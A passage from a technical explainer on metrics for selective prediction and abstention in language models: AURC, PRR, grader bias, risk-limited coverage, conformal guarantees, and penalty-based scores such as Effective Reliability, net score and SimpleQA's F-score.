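where G is the share of all cases whose confidence is no higher than that of the case in question. The weights average exactly 1, so AURC takes the ordinary error rate and redistributes it towards the confident end. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69 and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6. Beyond that the weight grows without limit.

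A finite test limits the weight an answer can get. The usual calculation gives the most confident of n answers a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 5.2 for 100 questions and 9.8 for 10,000. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is generally biased on a finite test but approaches the true value as the test grows. They also derive an alternative that replaces each weight with −ln(1 − i/(n + 1)), where i is the answer's position counting from the least confident. This alternative always gives a slightly lower estimate, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the test grows.

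The difference can be considerable on small tests. With the alternative weights, X's AURC falls from 0.303 to 0.249, while Y's only falls from 0.149 to 0.139. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses another method, joining the points of the curve with straight lines and dividing the area by the range of coverage they span. That would give X 0.270 and Y 0.155. X's AURC is higher than Y's under all three methods, but a difference between AURCs from two papers may be due to how each paper calculated the area. The Pap smear paper also notes that combining the predictions of five separately calibrated classifiers into one curve can give a quite different AURC from averaging their five areas.

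Tied confidence scores are another complication. A language model that states its confidence as a percentage may well give the same figure for many answers, and the order of those answers is then arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders, so the result doesn't depend on how the file lists the answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in their input order, so the model would score better than it should if the file happened to list right answers first.

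### The prediction rejection ratio

Papers on text generation often report another summary, the prediction rejection ratio or PRR. It compares the model's curve with the curves of a random and a perfect ranking:

PRR = (area between the model's curve and the random one) / (area between the perfect curve and the random one).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. A ranking that tends to place errors above right answers scores below 0.

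The curve has changed since the ratio was introduced. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) describes a version in which the tester replaces answers one by one, starting with the least confident, with correct answers from an oracle. The error rate over the whole test falls as more answers are replaced. With a random ranking, it falls in a straight line to zero, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) also explains.

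For answers that are simply right or wrong, this is the generalised risk, read from full coverage downwards. The area under the random line is r/2, the area under the perfect curve is r²/2 on a large test, and the area under the model's curve is AUGRC. Substituting the formula for AUGRC gives PRR = 2 · AUROC − 1, so the original PRR ranks confidence scores in the same order as AUROC. Pugnana and Ruggieri give the same relation for the Gini coefficient, a credit-scoring measure that also compares a ranking with a random and a perfect one.

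*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), which helped to set the practice for language models, instead plots the average quality of the answers that remain. With right-or-wrong answers that average is one minus the selective risk, so this PRR is a rescaled AURC:

PRR = (r − AURC) / (r − AURC of the perfect ranking).

PRR also weights confident errors heavily. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out that PRR, unlike AUROC, works with graded quality scores, such as those for translations and summaries.

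That paper calculates PRR only over the first half of the rejections, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of a model's answers would be impractical for most applications. *ReDAct* (2026) uses the same limit to stop heavy rejection from artificially inflating quality. The limit excludes the region where AURC is most sensitive, and it reverses the result for X and Y.

| How PRR is calculated | X | Y |
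|---|---|---|
| Declined answers replaced with correct ones | 0 | 0 |
| Average quality of remaining answers, all coverages | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| Average quality of remaining answers, coverage of 50% and above | 0.29 | −0.33 |

The same general formula, under the same name, can show the models tied, Y far better, or X far better. The example is extreme, but published methods do differ this much. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) computes PRR over only the first 10% of rejections on one dataset and the first 30% on another. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses the full range and sets quality to a perfect 1 where no answers remain. A PRR means little unless the paper also states the curve and the range.

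### When the grader shares a bias with the confidence score

Every score in this family needs a correctness label for each answer, and for free text the label comes from a grader. If the grader makes mistakes at random, AUROC moves towards 0.5 but doesn't favour any method. Santilli and colleagues prove that when the grader's mistakes are correlated with the confidence score, AUROC systematically favours some methods over others.

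Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are correct. A confidence score that ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness here. If the grader wrongly marks 20 of the correct long answers as incorrect, the measured AUROC rises to 0.71. It would stay at 0.50 if those 20 errors were split evenly between short and long answers.

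Answer length is a realistic source of trouble because it affects both the confidence score and the grade. One common confidence score is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the successive words or word fragments, each below one, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. Several common graders also give higher scores to short answers. ROUGE-L, for instance, measures the overlap between an answer and a short reference text, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks for the extra words.

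Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four question-answering datasets. Changing the grader changed both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive when the grader relied on word overlap or similarity between text embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

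To check which graders to trust, the team had four people label each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed with the people most. The overlap graders' labels also depended heavily on the threshold score for counting an answer as correct. AUROC requires this threshold because it works only with right-or-wrong labels. At some thresholds, a grader gave nearly every answer the same label.

The team recommends language-model judges, provided they are first checked against human judgements on the task at hand. A judge may favour a particular vocabulary or style, which may also affect the confidence score. Shared mistakes are more likely when the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence score. The experiments cover only questions with a single reference answer, and the proof concerns AUROC, but AURC, AUGRC and PRR are calculated from the same graders' labels. Marking a confident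 right answer wrong would damage AURC most.

### Errors of unequal cost, and models that only answer or decline

Even with correct labels, AURC ignores how serious each error is. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *UtilityBench* that a wrong drug dose and a wrong algebra answer affect AURC equally if they have the same rank. They give each of 15,000 questions a severity score, based on language models' comparisons of how serious an error would be. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order of severity had a correlation of 0.71 with human judgements. Half of the questions have no proper answer, and abstaining on one of these earns as much credit as correctly answering one that does. At each cut-off, their UtilityAUC metric keeps the most confident responses and replaces the rest with abstentions, then averages the net benefit over all cut-offs. As in AUGRC, a response's weight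 falls linearly with its confidence rank.

Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored higher on UtilityAUC, 0.82 to 0.73. Gemini avoided more of the heavily penalised errors and declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the main comparison has no real confidence scores. Most of the models were available only through their companies' interfaces, so Lei and colleagues scored each response 1 if it answered and 0 if it declined. The area therefore depends on a single split between the two groups. When the team also asked five models to state their confidence on 3,000 of the questions, UtilityAUC rose by 5.6 to 6.5 points on a hundred-point scale. The gain was only 2.9 to 4.3 points when the prompt also told the models that they could decline. The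 stated confidences thus contained information about which answers were reliable that the decisions to answer or decline did not.

When a tester forces a model to answer every question and records its confidence in each answer, AUROC, AURC, AUGRC and PRR measure the quality of those confidences but not of the model's decisions about when to abstain. A chatbot that is always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, even if it never declines to answer and its users receive every wrong answer.

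## Fixing the error rate and reporting coverage

A hospital that will accept at most one wrong answer in twenty needs to know how many questions a system can answer within that limit and how many will be left for the staff. Coverage at a fixed selective risk measures this, so it is more useful to the hospital than an average over every cut-off.

A maximum error rate can also be easier to set than a penalty for abstaining. Franc and colleagues note that the penalty is difficult to set when errors and abstentions are measured in different units, such as injuries and staff hours. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An engineer may know what error rate is tolerable even though it is hard to weigh a wrong decision against an unnecessary handover.

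### Reading both measures off the curve

Write s(c) for the selective risk when the model keeps the share c of answers in which it is most confident. Then

coverage at risk r* = the largest c for which s(c) ≤ r*,

risk at coverage c* = s(c*).

On a graph of risk against coverage, with coverage on the horizontal axis, the coverage at risk r* is given by the rightmost point of the curve on or below a horizontal line at r*. The rightmost point is used because a curve can start above the limit and drop below it later, as Model X's did after its confident first error. The risk at coverage c* is the height of the curve at c*. Based on the five coverages listed for Model A, its coverage at 10% risk is 40%, and its risk at 80% coverage is 27.5%. Risk at 80% coverage suits a deployer whose staff can take only 20 of every 100 questions, so the model must answer the other 80.

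Accuracy limits coverage. If a fraction a of all answers is correct, a perfect ranking keeps every correct answer and as many wrong ones as the risk limit r* allows, so the maximum coverage is a/(1 − r*), capped at 100%. For Model A at 10% risk, the maximum is 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. The gap between 40% and 67% is due entirely to imperfect ranking.

### Two early experiments and a recent one

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used coverage at a fixed error rate to study questions unlike those a model had trained on. They trained BERT, a language model, on SQuAD, where each answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other collections, such as trivia questions or questions about news articles.

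The simplest confidence score was the probability BERT assigned to its chosen answer. The alternative was a small separate classifier that predicted whether BERT was right, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. One version of this classifier was trained on SQuAD alone. Another was also trained on questions from a second collection, but never on questions from the test collection. The figures are averages over 20 pairings of collections.

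| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% selective accuracy | Coverage at 90% selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a second collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT's answers are the same in every row. Its own probabilities did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different questions. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar collections. Any single cut-off therefore let through too many answers to questions from the unfamiliar collections.

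*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter risk limit of 1% for models that answer questions about photographs. People with visual impairments might use such a model and would probably have no way to check its answers. The test had about 106,000 questions, each with ten human answers. A response that matched at least four of them earned full credit, and fewer matches earned partial credit, so risk here is the average credit lost on answered questions.

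CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models, scored 70.0% when it answered every question. With its own top probability as the confidence score, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions at 1% risk. A separately trained network that estimated how much credit each answer would earn raised this coverage to 15.7%, and a perfect ranking would have raised it to 65.7%. At 20% risk, the two confidence scores gave nearly the same coverage, 82.3% and 82.7%. Averaging over the whole curve would have diluted the difference at low risk, which matters most to a cautious user.

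The risk limit can also change which model covers more questions. At 1% risk, the less accurate ViLBERT covered 7.5% of the questions using its own probabilities, slightly more than CLIP-ViL. At 5% risk, CLIP-ViL covered 34.1% and ViLBERT 28.6%. ViLBERT's narrow lead at 1% risk comes from a single training run and may be due to chance.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives figures for newer but still small language models. It compares a score based on the average likelihood of an answer's words with one based on asking the same model to verify its answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, verification raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3% and lowered error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%.

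The first change looks much larger, but both describe the same pair of curves. Where a curve is nearly flat just above the limit, a modest drop in risk can increase coverage greatly. Reporting both figures is safer. The gain also depended on the test. On TruthfulQA, verification lowered Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a score based on the answer's total likelihood did better, at 37.5%.

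### From an observed rate to a guaranteed one

At 20% coverage, Model A made one error in 20 answers, an observed risk of 5%. A model with a true risk of 20% would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so a deployer who has promised to stay within a risk limit needs an upper bound on the true risk.

Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples, a risk limit and a small probability δ of being wrong about the guarantee. Their procedure has four steps:

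1. Choose a cut-off, and count the n answers it accepts and the k errors among them.
2. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have probability δ′, by solving Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, with j running from 0 to k.
3. If b is below the limit, lower the cut-off to accept more answers. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible cut-offs each time.

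If the true error rate were above b, a result this good would have a probability below δ′. Each additional cut-off tested is another chance to get a good result by luck, so the procedure sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of cut-offs it tries, which is log₂ m rounded up.

They used about 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 to set the cut-off and another 5,000 to test it. With an error limit of 1% and a δ of 0.001, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage was lower on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, even with a looser limit of 2%. The classifier answered 59.4% of cases when any of its five best guesses could count as right, and 25.9% when only the first could.

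### How many answers a 1% claim takes

With no errors, the sum in step 2 has only one term, and the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. To claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, using one cut-off fixed in advance, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

or 299 answered questions without a single error. One error raises the requirement to 473 answers and two errors raise it to 628.

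These counts include only answered questions, so a model with 40% coverage would have to be asked about 748 questions to produce 299 answers. One with CLIP-ViL's 6.8% coverage would need about 4,400, slightly more than SimpleQA contains. Searching for the cut-off on the same data also raises the number of answers needed. With 1,000 labelled questions, the halving search tries ten cut-offs, so each needs 99.5% confidence, and the error-free minimum rises from 299 to 528 answers.

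A model that meets the error limit can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. A larger sample fixes this because the model can make a few errors and still pass.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes a similar point with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound that works at any error rate:

P(observed and true selective risk differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

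For 20 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. The strictest error limits usually leave the fewest answers, so the figures a cautious deployer cares about most are the least certain.

### Conformal abstention and its denominator

For language models, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapt conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to limit future errors without assumptions about how the model works. Take n labelled questions, and let W(λ) be the number of wrong answers the model gives if it declines whenever its confidence is below λ. The rule chooses the lowest λ for which

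(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for a wrong answer on the next question. With 999 labelled questions and α at 5%, the model may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The chance that it answers a new question wrongly is then at most α, on average over sets of labelled questions. An unlucky set can still yield a cut-off that breaks this limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter rules that keep the error rate within the limit with high probability.

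The error rate's denominator is all questions, as in generalised risk, so a model that always declines meets any limit. With a 10% limit on this rate, Model A can reach 60% coverage. It then gives ten wrong answers per hundred questions, but because it answers only 60 of them, 17% of the answers users receive are wrong. If the 10% limit applies instead to selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, Model A's coverage is 40%. Anyone who publishes "a 10% error guarantee" should specify the denominator, since most users would probably assume the stricter meaning.

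The proof works with the looser denominator because raising the cut-off can remove wrong answers but never add them, so W never goes up. But if one of ten accepted answers is wrong and the higher cut-off removes a right one, selective risk rises from 10% to 11%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard conformal theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the error rate among accepted answers. It cites a method called COIN, which limits that rate with upper confidence bounds instead.

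Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out the same problem with the 2017 halving search, which can miss a suitable cut-off when risk doesn't fall steadily. However, the search also returns the bound for its final cut-off, so the user can check whether that bound is within the limit.

The paper's experiments used Gemini Pro, a Google model. The model answered each question, generated ten more answers, and estimated how many of the ten agreed with the first. On questions about people's schedules, with 3,200 labelled examples and a 10% error limit, it declined 11.7% of the test questions and answered 8.2% of them wrongly. The selective risk, which counts only answered questions, was about 9.3%. This is close to the error rate over all questions because the model declined so few.

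None of these guarantees sets a minimum coverage. Learn then Test, another method for setting such limits, can control the error among answered questions (the selective risk) at a stated confidence. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found that the work it reviewed maximises or reports coverage without guaranteeing it jointly with selective risk. It proposes requiring guarantees on both, which would rule out a system that meets its error limit by declining nearly every question.

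### Cut-offs and graders that flatter the model

Kamath et al. and Whitehead et al. report the highest coverage possible on the test questions within each error limit. This is a fair way to compare confidence scores, but it overstates how well a model will do in use, because whoever deploys the model has to choose the cut-off before seeing the answers.

Whitehead and colleagues checked the difference with another model, VisualBERT, by choosing cut-offs on separate questions. Across limits from 1% to 20%, the risk on the test differed from the target by at most 0.26 percentage points. A miss of that size matters little at 20% but more at 1%, where the trained network's actual risk was 1.22%, about a fifth over the limit. Its coverage was also 2.8 points higher than the limit allowed. They used about 22,000 questions to choose the cut-offs, and a smaller set would tend to give larger misses.

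Grading mistakes matter more when fewer errors are permitted. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers to trivia questions that had been marked wrong, and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the reference in where they began or ended. Whitehead and colleagues found that such mistakes were much less common. They reread the answers marked entirely wrong at cut-offs tuned for Effective Reliability, a score that penalizes errors heavily, and about 93% were in fact wrong. Correcting the others did not change the ranking of confidence scores.

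A lenient grader can undermine the guarantee. For the schedule questions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers matched, and set its strictness using 100 hand-checked pairs. They calculated that the measured error rate could be, on average, up to 5 percentage points below the true rate. They tested limits of 5% and 10%, so a model that met the 5% limit according to the grader could have been wrong on 10% of the questions.

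### When the questions change

Every guarantee above assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. In BERT's results on unfamiliar collections, the same probability corresponded to very different error rates, so a cut-off that is safe for one mix of questions may not be safe for another.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this on three small open models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set one cut-off for all questions and changed the proportions of different groups, such as easy and hard questions. In up to 47% of trials, the error rate within at least one group exceeded the limit. A limit on the overall error rate doesn't guarantee that each group stays within it, and a user who asks mostly hard questions gets the hard group's error rate.

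Salem and colleagues' remedy sets a separate cut-off for each group and splits δ among the groups. On ARC-Challenge it removed every observed violation for two of the models but lowered their coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. They acknowledge that zero violations in 500 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. This follows from the same arithmetic that gives 299 answers for a 1% claim.

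The method is hard to apply to small groups. With a 10% error limit and 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 answers with no errors, and if five groups split δ = 0.05 equally, each needs 44. The method also requires choosing the groups that matter in advance, and a deployer may not foresee which questions will cause trouble.

### A chatbot with only one point

Model B has only one point, 60% coverage at 17% risk. If the risk limit is 20%, the model passes, but the tester can't tell whether it could have answered more questions within that limit. If the limit is 10%, the model fails, and the tester can't tell whether declining ten more questions would have been enough.

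Repeated sampling can supply a coarse score. Counting how many of ten extra answers agree with the first gives eleven possible values, so the curve has at most eleven points with nonzero coverage. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a finer score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible count, but a chatbot's provider may not offer access to those probabilities.

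## Charging a fixed price for wrong answers

Model B's 60% coverage and 17% risk are enough to score it if the tester first decides how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The total score is

R − L · W,

which the tester can divide by N to compare tests of different lengths. The error penalty L is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one.

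The argument for such a score is that a false answer usually harms the user more than an abstention does. Accuracy treats the two the same, and selective accuracy excludes abstentions. A penalty for wrong answers allows a single score to include both and count wrong answers as worse.

Whitehead and colleagues also give practical reasons for using the score. A deployer may find it easier to set a penalty for one error than to name a tolerable error rate. The score also works for any model, including one that never declines, and gives a single number for ranking competition entries. Risk limits are less suited to such rankings because two models whose cut-offs are chosen on separate tuning questions will miss the limit by different amounts, so their coverages are not strictly comparable.

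### When answering pays

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p). Declining scores 0, so answering is better when

p > L/(1 + L) = t.

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The penalty L needed for a threshold t is L = t/(1 − t), which rises steeply as t approaches 1, so a threshold of 99% requires a penalty of 99. The quarter-point deduction on the old SAT gives a threshold of 20%, which equals the chance of guessing correctly among five options.

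Kalai and colleagues point out that a tester can create the same incentive without negative marks, by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns them back into 1, 0 and −L, so the two versions always rank models the same way. They find rewarding abstentions easier to explain than penalizing wrong answers. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit, a test-taker can see that guessing makes sense only when they are more than 75% confident.

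The threshold also applies to the total, R − L · W, which is positive exactly when selective accuracy is above t. With a penalty of 9, a model has to get more than 90% of its answers right to score above zero, and Wei and colleagues noted that none of the models they tested in 2024 did this on SimpleQA. But a positive total doesn't mean every answer was worth giving. Model B's selective accuracy of 83% keeps its total positive for any penalty below 5, even if some of its 60 answers were wild guesses.

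### Chow's rule

The threshold is a restatement of the rule in Chow's 1970 paper, which Franc and colleagues credit with the cost-based model of abstention. Chow counted losses instead of points. In the usual modern version, an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of c. The best policy is to answer only when the most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the threshold is 80%.

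Subtracting each score from 1 and dividing by 1 + L converts points into losses: 0 for a right answer, 1/(1 + L) for an abstention and 1 for a wrong answer. The rejection cost is therefore c = 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t, so a rejection cost of 0.2 is equivalent to an error penalty of 4.

Chow also related this cost to the tradeoff between errors and rejections. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, which here is c. The next answer a model would withhold is right with probability 1 − c, so withholding it removes c of an error on average. Each additional abstention therefore removes half an error and half a right answer at a penalty of 1, but a tenth of an error and nine tenths of a right answer at a penalty of 9. As a model abstains more, each further abstention prevents fewer errors, and the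 penalty determines where it should stop.

The rule requires probability estimates accurate enough to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the system should answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, so confusing the two does no harm. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. At a penalty of 3, a language model that follows the rule will give answers in which it has 90% confidence. If only 70% of those answers are right, it loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

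### The penalty at which two models tie

With a penalty of L points per wrong answer, Model A scores 60 − 40L and Model B scores 50 − 10L. They tie at about 46.7 points when L = 1/3. A leads at any lower penalty and B at any higher one.

The tie has a simple interpretation. A gives 40 more answers than B, with 10 more right and 30 more wrong. Its additional answers are in effect right a quarter of the time, and a penalty of 1/3 gives a threshold of 25%, so at that price they add nothing. In general, if one model has more right answers and more wrong ones than another, they tie at

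L = (difference in right answers) / (difference in wrong answers).

Real models can tie at a very low penalty. When Kalai and colleagues asked SimpleQA questions normally, o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers per hundred than GPT-5-mini and 56.0 more wrong ones. The two tie at a penalty of 0.08, so GPT-5-mini scores higher for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is even a tenth as bad as a right answer is good.

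### Scores in use and the thresholds they imply

Whitehead and colleagues call their version Effective Reliability. A right answer to a question about a photograph earns its usual credit, an abstention earns nothing, and an entirely wrong answer loses c points. Here c is the error penalty, not Chow's rejection cost. They adapted the score from an older "effectiveness function" that would also have penalized abstentions. Because Effective Reliability doesn't penalize them, a model's maximum score is its ordinary accuracy, whatever the value of c. The model reaches that maximum if it abstains on exactly the questions it would get entirely wrong.

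They tested penalties of 1, 10 and 100, and used a separate set of questions to choose the confidence cut-off for each penalty. The results below, in points per hundred questions, are for CLIP-ViL, whose ceiling is 70.0.

| Penalty | Threshold | Answers everything | Declines by its own probability | Declines by a trained network | Coverage with trained network | Selective risk with trained network |
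|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79.1% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 91% | −153.3 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 39.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 99% | −2,162.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The threshold of 50% led to a selective risk of only 18% because the threshold applies to the least reliable answer the model should still give, and most of its answers are more reliable than that. If a hospital will accept one wrong answer in twenty, setting t to 95% would therefore make the system decline more often than necessary.

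Partial credit complicates the threshold. An answer that matches only one of the ten human answers earns 0.3 points, while one that matches none can lose 100. When the penalty is high, a model benefits greatly from giving an answer that at least one person might have given.

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use Effective Reliability with a penalty of 1 to test models that read text in images and videos. Their motivating example is misreading a "50 mph" sign as "60 mph", which could cause a serious crash. Yet a penalty of 1 encourages a model to report a speed limit to which it assigns only a 51% chance of being right. They also report three other measures, including selective accuracy.

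*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 4,409 questions for systems that look up information before they answer. In one of its tasks, the system gets up to five web pages per question. These pages contain the needed facts only about 69% of the time, so the system often has good reason to decline. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The penalty reflects the harm that invented answers do to users' trust. The automatic version merges the first two grades into one worth 1 point.

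This merger lowers the threshold for half-point answers. Under human grading, a system whose best answer would earn half a point should give it only if p is above 2/3, because 0.5p − (1 − p) has to be positive. Under automatic grading, p only has to be above 1/2.

Wei and colleagues also suggested a penalty score for SimpleQA, but left its size to the user. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted the suggestion with a penalty of 1. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones, p partially correct ones and a abstentions, the score is

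Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it declines every question. A partially correct answer is one that is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8, and it counts the same as an abstention. A model that knows only the rough figure is therefore not penalized for giving it.

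Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a "net score" in its system cards. Kalai and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.6 and describe the score as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. With no partially correct answers, the formula is the same as that of the Omniscience Index:

net score = (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines the metric the same way and calls it the key one on three factual tests that the model took without web search. Anthropic again sorted answers into right, wrong and declined when it tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions about 41 subjects.

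| Score | Partly right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold for a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Reliability | Part of a point | −1, −10 or −100 | 50%, 91% or 99% |
| CRAG, human grading | 0.5 | −1 | 50% |
| CRAG, automatic grading | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| SimpleQA's suggested penalty | No such grade | −9 in the example | 90% |
| Omniscience Index | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Net score | No such grade | −1 | 50% |

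Most of these scores use a penalty of 1. This penalty is easy to explain, but it implies that a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which is a low standard for medical or legal questions.

### SimpleQA's F-score as a hidden penalty

The single number that Wei and colleagues actually reported for SimpleQA has no visible penalty. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, which simplifies to

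F = 2R / (N + R + W),

or twice the right answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of answers. Model A has an F-score of 120/200 = 60% and Model B has 100/160 = 62.5%.

To find the implied threshold, suppose a model answers one question that it had declined. The denominator grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The numerator grows by 2 if the answer is right, so by 2p on average. Writing M for N + R + W, the expected F-score rises if

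(2R + 2p) / (M + 1) > 2R / M,

which simplifies to p > R/M, or

p > F/2.

Answering is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Since F is at most 100%, the threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lower for worse models. An error penalty of F/(2 − F) would create the same incentive, and it reaches 1 only for a perfect model.

This is a case of a more general result. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) studies classifiers that label cases as positive or negative and are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest F1 score it can achieve. If its scores carry no information, it gets its highest F1 score by labelling every case positive. Similarly, a language model whose confidence doesn't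 distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets its highest F-score by answering everything.

Wei and colleagues understate the problem when they warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. They prove that such a guess raises the expected score whatever the other counts are. The proof is correct, but it sets the chance of being right at one half and doesn't show how much lower that chance could be while guessing still helps. If 50% really were the threshold, the F-score would encourage no more guessing than the net score does.

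The table applies the formula to five of the models in their 2024 results. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Guessing pays above | Equivalent penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 0.04 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.04 | −81.9 |
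| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 17.5% | 0.21 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | 19.2% | 0.24 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | 22.4% | 0.29 | −5.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Their net scores are 67 points apart. If Haiku had answered all the questions it declined and got 5% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 8.2% to 8.9%, and its wrong answers from about 20 to 91 per hundred questions.

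The F-score has some advantages, since nobody has to choose a penalty and a model that declines everything gets zero, the lowest possible score. Later benchmarks adopted it despite the published warning. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) uses it for 41 models, and *OpenHuEval* (2025) uses it for questions about Hungary. On such tests, a model with an F-score of 20% can expect to raise its score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is better than one in ten.

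### Choosing a penalty that nobody knows

Any penalty score needs a value for L, and no study has established the right one. Wei and colleagues concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues set L to 1 because that equals the reward for a right answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to cost-based methods in general because the costs are usually unknown in practice.

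Defenders of a fixed penalty can reply that every score penalizes wrong answers at some rate, since accuracy sets the penalty at zero and the F-score lets it depend on the model. Kalai and colleagues take roughly this position on the net score, saying that a 50% threshold doesn't suit every case but is arguably better than the 0% threshold that accuracy implies. A tester also often needs only a rough idea of the penalty, L. For example, knowing that L is above 0.08 is enough to choose between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

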